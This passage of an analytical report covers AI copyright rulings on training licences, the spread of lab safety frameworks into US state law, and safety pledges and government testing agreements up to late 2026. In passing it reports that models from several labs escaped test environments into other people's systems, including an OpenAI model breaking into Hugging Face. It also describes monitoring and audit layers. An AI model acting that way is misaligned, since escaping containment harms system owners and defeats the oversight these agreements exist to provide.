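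Alsup conceded in Bartz that a market for training licences might develop, but wrote that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Two days later, in a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also refused to count lost licence fees as harm when the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. He worried much more that models could flood the market with cheap competing books, which he thought would make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. Meta won because the authors, whose lawyers had focused on the failed licensing argument, offered hardly any evidence of such flooding.

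The appeal in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS is the first in which a federal appeals court has ruled on AI training. ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, who took many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the Westlaw database. The trial court held that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair use. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), the judge found harm to Thomson Reuters' research business and to its right to sell data for training.

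On appeal, the two sides disagreed about whether the second market existed. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS's own conduct showed that it did, because ROSS had asked for a licence, been refused and then paid someone else for training data. ROSS replied that there could be no market because nobody else had used headnotes for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank supporting ROSS, objected more basically that courts should count harm only to markets for protected expression, and a fee for learning patterns from a text doesn't obviously belong to such a market (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

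The appeals court sided with Thomson Reuters. According to Mills, it reasoned that the company already trained its own AI products on its headnotes, and that a market could exist even though the company hadn't licensed the headnotes to outsiders. If other courts follow this reasoning, owners won't need signed licences to show that a market exists, and the AP and Axel Springer deals will matter less than the Copyright Alliance's brief suggests.

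Mills goes too far in also concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS's AI generated no text of its own. The court also called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads the finding of market harm as based on ROSS's aim of replacing Westlaw.

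Those last words may reconcile most of the rulings. Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees for a transformative use, while the appeals court counted them for a use that was barely transformative. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI involve the same disagreement over how to measure market harm. But the appeals judges never had to resolve that disagreement for a chatbot.

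The New York judge in the OpenAI cases may have to decide whether the licences AI labs have signed weigh against a fair use defence. He is bound by the Texaco decision, which counted lost licensing fees as market harm and so helps the publishers suing OpenAI. He is also bound by a 2006 decision from the same appeals court about a book that reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at a small size without permission. The court found that use transformative and declined to count the lost fees. It added that the book's publisher could rely on fair use for some images even though it had been willing to pay for others. OpenAI would probably want to make a similar argument about its deals with AP and Axel Springer. If the judge finds training transformative, the signed licences will probably count for little, but if he doesn't, they could be among the publishers' best evidence.

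### Did the early sellers undersell everyone else?

Critics say the early sellers took what they were offered before anyone knew what their content was worth. The Information reported in January 2024 that OpenAI was offering some publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Each cheap licence may also have weakened the next publisher's position, as in the divide-and-conquer models. Selling training rights too cheaply is hard to undo, because training on an archive still shapes an AI model after the contract ends. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Kari McMahon of A Media Operator, a newsletter on the media business, complained of "knee-jerk" deals that could make industry-wide standards harder to reach.

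The defence of the early deals is that there was hardly any market to undersell. Before July 2023 no large news organisation had announced a licence for training chatbots, and labs usually paid nothing. The AP and Axel Springer deals showed that a lab would pay, and publishers that refused to sell could then cite those contracts in court.

Later prices suggest that AP's deal did not set a ceiling for large publishers. Ten months after AP signed, News Corp got a deal worth ten times the top of the range that OpenAI had reportedly been offering. But News Corp also signed five months after the Times sued, which gave OpenAI a new reason to pay newspaper companies well. The lawsuit may have raised News Corp's price more than the early licences did. There are too few deals and known prices to separate the two effects.

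Training rights are also less final than the complaint suggests, because labs keep training new models. Each model the old contract doesn't cover needs a fresh copy of the archive and perhaps a new licence. Early sellers with short contracts could ask for more at renewal, and a most-favoured terms clause would have let them ask sooner.

There is little evidence that early deals lowered the prices offered to small publishers, mainly because few of them have received any offer. The early deals did leave them with a practice of negotiating alone and in private. That worked for AP, Axel Springer and News Corp, which have lawyers and famous archives, but a lab won't do it thousands of times for local papers. The Reuters Institute describes this as the problem that collective licensing is meant to solve. The alternatives are only now starting, with Yahoo's collective licence and with SPUR, a coalition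 setting standards for how AI firms use and pay for news. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times, the news agency AFP and the Economist joined in October 2026. If a second buyer adopts Yahoo's terms, a local paper could get a licence that News Corp had no part in writing.

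## How one lab's safety policy was copied and written into law

A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Unlike most content licences, these frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them line by line. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published their own, and lawmakers in California and New York had made such documents compulsory. Two months later, Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise that had made its original framework demanding.

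### The first policy and its followers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards required at that level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the research centre GovAI, says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

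On the web page where it logs each version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it wants to give other companies an example to draw on, and calls for risk rules that are "proportional, iterative, and exportable." OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

It isn't clear that these two labs copied Anthropic. All three had signed the White House's voluntary safety pledges in summer 2023, and all three could read METR's proposal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, credits METR's proposal as a source for its approach. The early frameworks may therefore resemble each other because an outside body brought the idea to everyone, as happened with the AI labs' school agreements.

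The evidence of direct copying is better for later versions. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report on its models. Six months later OpenAI adopted reports with almost the same names, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges the parallel with Anthropic's policy in a footnote. In another footnote, it credits Meta's framework, which had followed Anthropic's and was then about two months old, with helping to shape the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track.

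Some of the vocabulary looks borrowed too. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic had "Capability Thresholds", and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, a scale that OpenAI also used until it dropped the two lower grades in 2025. Four-step scales are common in risk management, though, so Microsoft may not have taken its scale from OpenAI.

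### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security to prevent theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
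| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine elements. The gaps are all in later frameworks, and the demanding elements are missing most often. Part of the reason is that the companies differ. Cohere and Nvidia wrote mainly about risks in particular uses of AI, such as insecure code or discrimination, and have less reason to plan for a model that could help to build a weapon. That doesn't explain why xAI's framework lacks three of the nine, because xAI builds some of the most capable models.

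The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). The weapons thresholds often describe the same kind of person. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon. OpenAI's threshold concerns "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's includes a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science education. Weapons experts may have given all three companies the same advice, so this similarity is weaker evidence of copying than OpenAI's footnotes.

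A threshold also needs a baseline, since "help" means more help than a person could get elsewhere. If the baseline included other current models, each dangerous release by one lab would make the next lab's model look harmless. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. In its current threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023.

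### From a pledge to statutes

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Three of the sixteen already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The signatories promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

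Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025. The pledge's deadline probably influenced them more than Anthropic's example did, though the pledge asked for the kind of framework the first three labs already had. Nobody could enforce the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, and adds that IBM only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covers AI on devices, so eight of the twenty signatories had no framework of the promised kind.

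The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic's policy once had a similar rule, which required it to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic dropped the rule in March 2025 as an unnecessary complication, then signed the Code that summer. It therefore has a duty to plan one step ahead again, whether or not the Code's drafters had its earlier rule in mind. Meta refused to sign the Code, although it had a framework of its own.

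California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to the largest developers whether or not they have made a voluntary pledge. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty, which earlier pledges and voluntary policies did not carry.

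New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

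| Text | Who sets the thresholds | When a company has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Safeguards for the next level aren't ready |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | It can't keep risk below its thresholds |
| EU Code, 2025 | Each company, within rules on tiers | It finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |
| SB 53, 2025 | Each company | No such duty, but it must explain how it decides |
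| RAISE Act, as amended | Each company | No such duty |

The thresholds, the tests and the published document all reached American law. The promise to stop did not.

METR has since turned the form into a template, an example framework with placeholder sections that any developer may copy without asking permission (METR, 2025). METR based it mainly on the EU Code and partly on its own comparison of company policies. A lab that fills in the template is therefore using a version of what METR proposed in 2023, which reached the template mainly through the EU Code.

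### How the promise to stop weakened

Anthropic's policy changed several times before the big rewrite. After the policy's first year, Anthropic listed small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months, because rushed testing gave worse results. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold, which nobody could measure with confidence. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under its stricter level of security, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change, but a lab that can rewrite a rule it finds hard to keep will usually have one.

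Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy on February 24. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the same problem as in the two-lab example, where a safety check hurt a lab almost twice as much when its rival skipped it. Anthropic adds that the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

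Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own commitments. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer have security roughly at the fourth level of a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. However, it promises that, whatever its rivals do, its safeguards against users seeking help with known chemical and biological weapons will remain at least as strong as they are now.

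Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, is the latest that METR's *Published company policies* lists. In it Anthropic commits itself to delay a model that could automate AI research in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures.** It will match or exceed their overall protection, and wait until it can.

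Most likely, several labs will be close together and at least one of them will be careless or secretive. In that case Anthropic promises no delay, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Another clause could make Anthropic's safeguards stronger. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This is a little like a most-favoured terms clause, with the public getting the better terms.

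OpenAI's current framework, version 2 from April 2025, has a clause for the case where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own if it can rigorously confirm what happened, and only if:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove it.

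Suppose two labs block 99% of dangerous requests and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. Under OpenAI's clause, either of the first two labs could drop to 81% if it judged that this added little danger. It might reach that judgment because anyone it refuses can already use the third lab's model. The least careful lab would then set the standard for all three, although the clause doesn't let any lab go below that standard.

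OpenAI's policy is to keep its safeguards unless it can prove that a rival is lax, so the policy still binds it when the facts are unclear. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it mostly does not bind the company in unclear cases. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The escape clause spread much as the original form did. Anthropic's October 2024 version had a footnote that let it consider lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on what others did, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. All three labs have the same competitive worry, so this order is weak evidence that they copied one another. The passage of Meta's policy that METR reproduces has no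 comparable clause, and in it Meta promises to stop development if it can't mitigate a critical risk.

OpenAI's framework got its first hard test in the summer of 2026. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it would halt further development at its highest threshold, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold. On August 7 it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyberattack abilities. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework.

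OpenAI did slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It is uncertain how much of this the framework caused, because another OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had some evidence for that judgement, since Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, against 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI had written the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself, all within a month.

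Both labs are now moving from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company is still working towards. Anthropic also uses "north star" for its industry-wide recommendations. An argument can be adapted to unforeseen dangers better than a list can, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab has broken its commitments.

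### A raised floor or a weak form

Anthropic's policy arguably raised the minimum standard for AI safety. Before it, no lab had published rules on when a model would be too dangerous to release, and a legislator who wanted such rules would have had to invent them. Now a dozen companies have written such rules, and the largest can face penalties in California for ignoring theirs.

OpenAI's compliance document, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, offers better evidence because it shows a company doing things it had decided against. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the compliance document has a section on harmful manipulation because the EU Code covers it. That section sets no levels and describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. The compliance document also reflects California's broader definition of catastrophe. It counts an incident with more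 than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's own framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The same document also supports the view that legislators adopted a weak form of the policy. Its upper tiers for biological weapons repeat OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the company's own wording became its legal text. But neither the tiers nor the passage on mitigations includes the rule to halt development at the Critical level. In the mitigations passage, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high. OpenAI names this compliance document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also handles the Californian law in a separate document. The duty to "comply with" a framework therefore applies to the text each lab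 wrote for the regulator, and each can freely revise its more ambitious policy.

The law also kept the companies' right to change their policies, which makes the other elements easy to undo. All twelve companies had reserved this right, and SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

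Legislators probably wouldn't have done better without a company model to copy, though. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had much the same ban on unreasonably dangerous releases as the first version of New York's bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Lawmakers in both states wanted stricter rules than the labs' own policies, and both governors refused. The labs' frameworks probably made it easier for the governors to settle for less, since the big labs could hardly object to a law that required what they already published. The first policy seems to have raised the minimum standard for disclosure but done little to spread its most valuable part, the duty to stop.

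In October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In its July policy Anthropic had favoured a much stronger approach, in which outside bodies decide whether a lab's safety argument is good enough. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". The rewrite matters because states can't require more than the federal minimum where a federal law overrides their own.

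## Safety pledges and testing agreements between labs and governments

A lab can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A promise to a government is a little harder to drop, because someone outside the company has a record of it and may ask about it later. These promises have been either safety pledges, in which several companies jointly announce commitments about their conduct, or testing agreements, in which one lab lets a government body evaluate its models, often before release.

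In the United States, both safety pledges and testing agreements began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, who rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. They therefore show which parts of a first agreement outlast the administration that sought it.

### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

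- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
- help outsiders to find and report security flaws;
- let users know when AI made something, for example with a watermark;
- publish what their systems can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
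- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies meant the promises to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The September announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has the same eight commitments as the July 2023 announcement, in almost the same words. It softens one phrase, changing the "insidiousness and prevalence" of dangers such as bias to their "potential magnitude and prevalence".

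The change in scope was more important. In the July version, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, pointed out that this left out every future model no better than GPT-4. That suited companies at the frontier, but a company like Adobe would have promised very little. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The later signatories therefore made a broader promise than the first seven had, although the rest of the text stayed the same. The White House wrote both versions, so their similarity doesn't prove that the first seven signatures mattered. But it already had a text that the biggest labs had accepted, and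 it changed only what would have made that text pointless for smaller ones.

### Did the signers keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

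The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points and Apple bottom with four.

| Score | Signed July 2023 | Signed September 2023 | Signed July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | | |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | | |
| 43–53% | | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Cohere | |
| 37% | Inflection | Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | |
| 13% | | | Apple |

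The first seven companies averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the commitments asked for. Inflection's score supports this. It signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored no better than the weakest of the September group, though Microsoft had hired most of its staff by the end of 2024. The other six July signers are the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large labs. The commitments describe what big frontier labs do, and signing early seems to have made little difference to a company that wasn't one.

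Companies got some points without doing anything extra. Four of the 30 indicators concern marks on AI-generated images and audio, and the half of the companies that made no such models still got all four points. Anthropic's score of 80% includes these four points, as do Inflection's 11 points. Every company also got a point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to sell them.

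Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The 22.9% average in the paper's results section can't be right. No company met all three indicators on weights, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21%.) A low score doesn't prove bad security, because the study counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to disclose their defences.

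More importantly, the study can't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because it includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before July 2023. The 53% measures how much of the pledge companies could be seen to meet, including what they were already doing.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both did so by signing testing agreements, which were separate from the pledge and more specific.

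### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026 Trump gave a lunch for technology executives, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack other systems by accident.
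2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments and into other people's systems.

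Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Trump AI accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign. Both companies had been among the first seven to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It had no dates either until December 3, when the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

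| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

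The auditor arrives a month before the company's standards are due. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, and the board meeting is only a goal. Still, by February 2027 outsiders will be able to check whether six companies did five fairly specific things, which was not possible with the 2023 commitments.

### What drafting first gained

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appears to have written the first draft of Trump's AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Politico confirmed the story with five people, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape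 the text. Meta declined to comment.

The White House wrote the 2023 text and took it to companies, whereas in 2026 a company proposed its own text to the White House. The results differ considerably.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Biden's White House | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
| What outside experts do | Test the models | Check the company's controls |
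| Who learns about the risks | The public, governments and other companies | The board |
| Theft of model weights | Covered | No commitment |
| Bias, privacy, marking AI content | Covered | No commitment |
| Fixing the problems that checks find | Only implied | Required, with board oversight |

The row on who learns about the risks probably matters most. In 2023 companies promised to publish reports and to tell governments what they knew. None of the accord's four commitments requires a company to disclose anything to outsiders. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but only with each other.

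The accord's audit standard is also lenient. The auditor has to assess whether a company's systems are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), but the accord sets no minimum for what the company must intend. If one lab sets an alarm to go off whenever a model tries to reach the internet during a test, and another sets its alarm to go off only once the model has broken into something, both labs pass as long as their alarms work.

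The accord's omissions may have more to do with its length than with its drafter's interests. A text of fewer than 400 words had to leave out most of the 2023 list, and although it doesn't mention weight security, there is no sign that anybody asked for that to be included and was refused. The drafter's interests remain a possible explanation because Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives promoted the accord, were both among the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security in the compliance study. Meta had also published the weights of its best models for years.

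A stronger case is that the draft set the meeting's agenda. Some of the executives at the lunch had called for a slowdown in AI development, and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from those calls, but the accord does not mention pace. It also doesn't create a regulator, though Washington had been discussing one a few weeks earlier and Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about it (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known advocate of slowing down, signed the accord and called it "a start". An executive who arrives at a lunch with the president and finds a reasonable one-page draft that rivals have already accepted can sign it or be the one who refused, but can't easily propose a different one.

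The draft may have gained Meta and the other companies little, because Trump probably wouldn't have signed anything much stricter. On the same day, he promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. The accord is also stricter than the 2023 commitments in one respect, since those didn't mention boards or auditors, and Meta now has to hire an auditor like the other companies.

Its structure also comes from the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Directors and lawyers already know how each layer works. That kind of familiarity helps keep boilerplate in use, and it may be why six rivals could agree on a text within about a week. Financial auditors, however, check accounts against a common set of rules that the company didn't write.

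The accord's wording could matter more later, because the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Labs have used earlier pledges this way. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments and the labs' partnerships with the government's testing body among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework. California's law followed the form of the labs' safety frameworks but left out the promise to stop. If Congress started from the accord, its starting text would provide for auditors but not public reports.

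### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six weeks after the White House lunch, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed a different pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

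OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the French one. Microsoft had just accepted the teachers' union's binding standard for schools, so a general dislike of commitments doesn't explain why it stayed out of the American accord. Given its size, Microsoft may have been reluctant to sign a text that a competitor wrote, but it could just as well have objected to a particular clause or wanted more time to consider it.

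There is little reason to think the accord was a template for the Paris Call. Both call for outside checks, but so did the 2023 commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments. The Paris Call also includes a promise to share alerts about incidents, which is not in any of the accord's four layers. The Paris Call commits its signers less firmly than the accord now does, because no task force has set dates for it.

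### The first testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department. The memoranda gave the institute direct access to the companies' models before and after release so that it could assess risks.

The American memoranda formalized something that at least one of the labs was already doing elsewhere. Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, two months before either lab signed the memoranda.

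The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also let it evaluate models before release. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the centre had completed over 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

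The two original memoranda, with OpenAI and Anthropic, had since changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes the department as saying that they "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

The three new labs' agreements kept the form of the 2024 ones, a voluntary memorandum with the same office that provides access before release. The new administration's priorities seem to have shaped the content of the updated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed first. Going first gave those two labs little lasting influence over the terms, and the three later labs very probably signed something closer to the 2026 text than to the 2024 one.

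Outsiders can't tell how much the renegotiation changed, because the department has published neither version. The purposes that the centre listed in May 2026 include "voluntary product improvements" and understanding "the state of international AI competition", and the second would look odd in an agreement about safety. But the centre may have adopted the new president's vocabulary in its press release while the contract stayed much the same. Outsiders also don't know whether a lab must hand over a model or can choose to, how long the testers get, whether they see a version without safeguards, or what happens when they find something alarming. Those details would show whether Google DeepMind accepted OpenAI's terms or negotiated its own.

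The administration could also have arrived at the same arrangement without the earlier one. In the spring of 2026 officials were talking to Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and any government would have wanted to look at such models early. That explains the timing of the new agreements well, but not why the testing took the form of memoranda with this office, which in 2025 had seemed likely to lose the work. The office already had staff, a method and two willing labs, so adding three more labs was easier than starting again.

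### Britain's memoranda

Britain has signed its own memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), and has published all three. They aren't legally binding and cover much more than testing. Joint work with the security institute is one item among several, and large parts concern using the labs' products in public services and bringing investment to Britain.

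| Date | Labs | Government body | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | US AI Safety Institute | No |
| February to December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | UK government | Yes |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic (renegotiated) | CAISI | No |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | No |

Anyone can compare the British texts to see which terms the government reused from one lab to the next, as researchers did with trade treaties. A fourth lab can read the first three labs' terms before negotiating its own. Only the Commerce Department can compare the American agreements, which gives it much the same advantage OpenAI has when it negotiates with a newspaper.

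The British memoranda are easier to publish because they contain fewer sensitive commitments. They state an intention to cooperate, while the rules for handling an unreleased model are presumably in other documents that Britain doesn't publish either. The published texts are therefore good evidence of how the British government spreads a partnership, but not of how its testers work.

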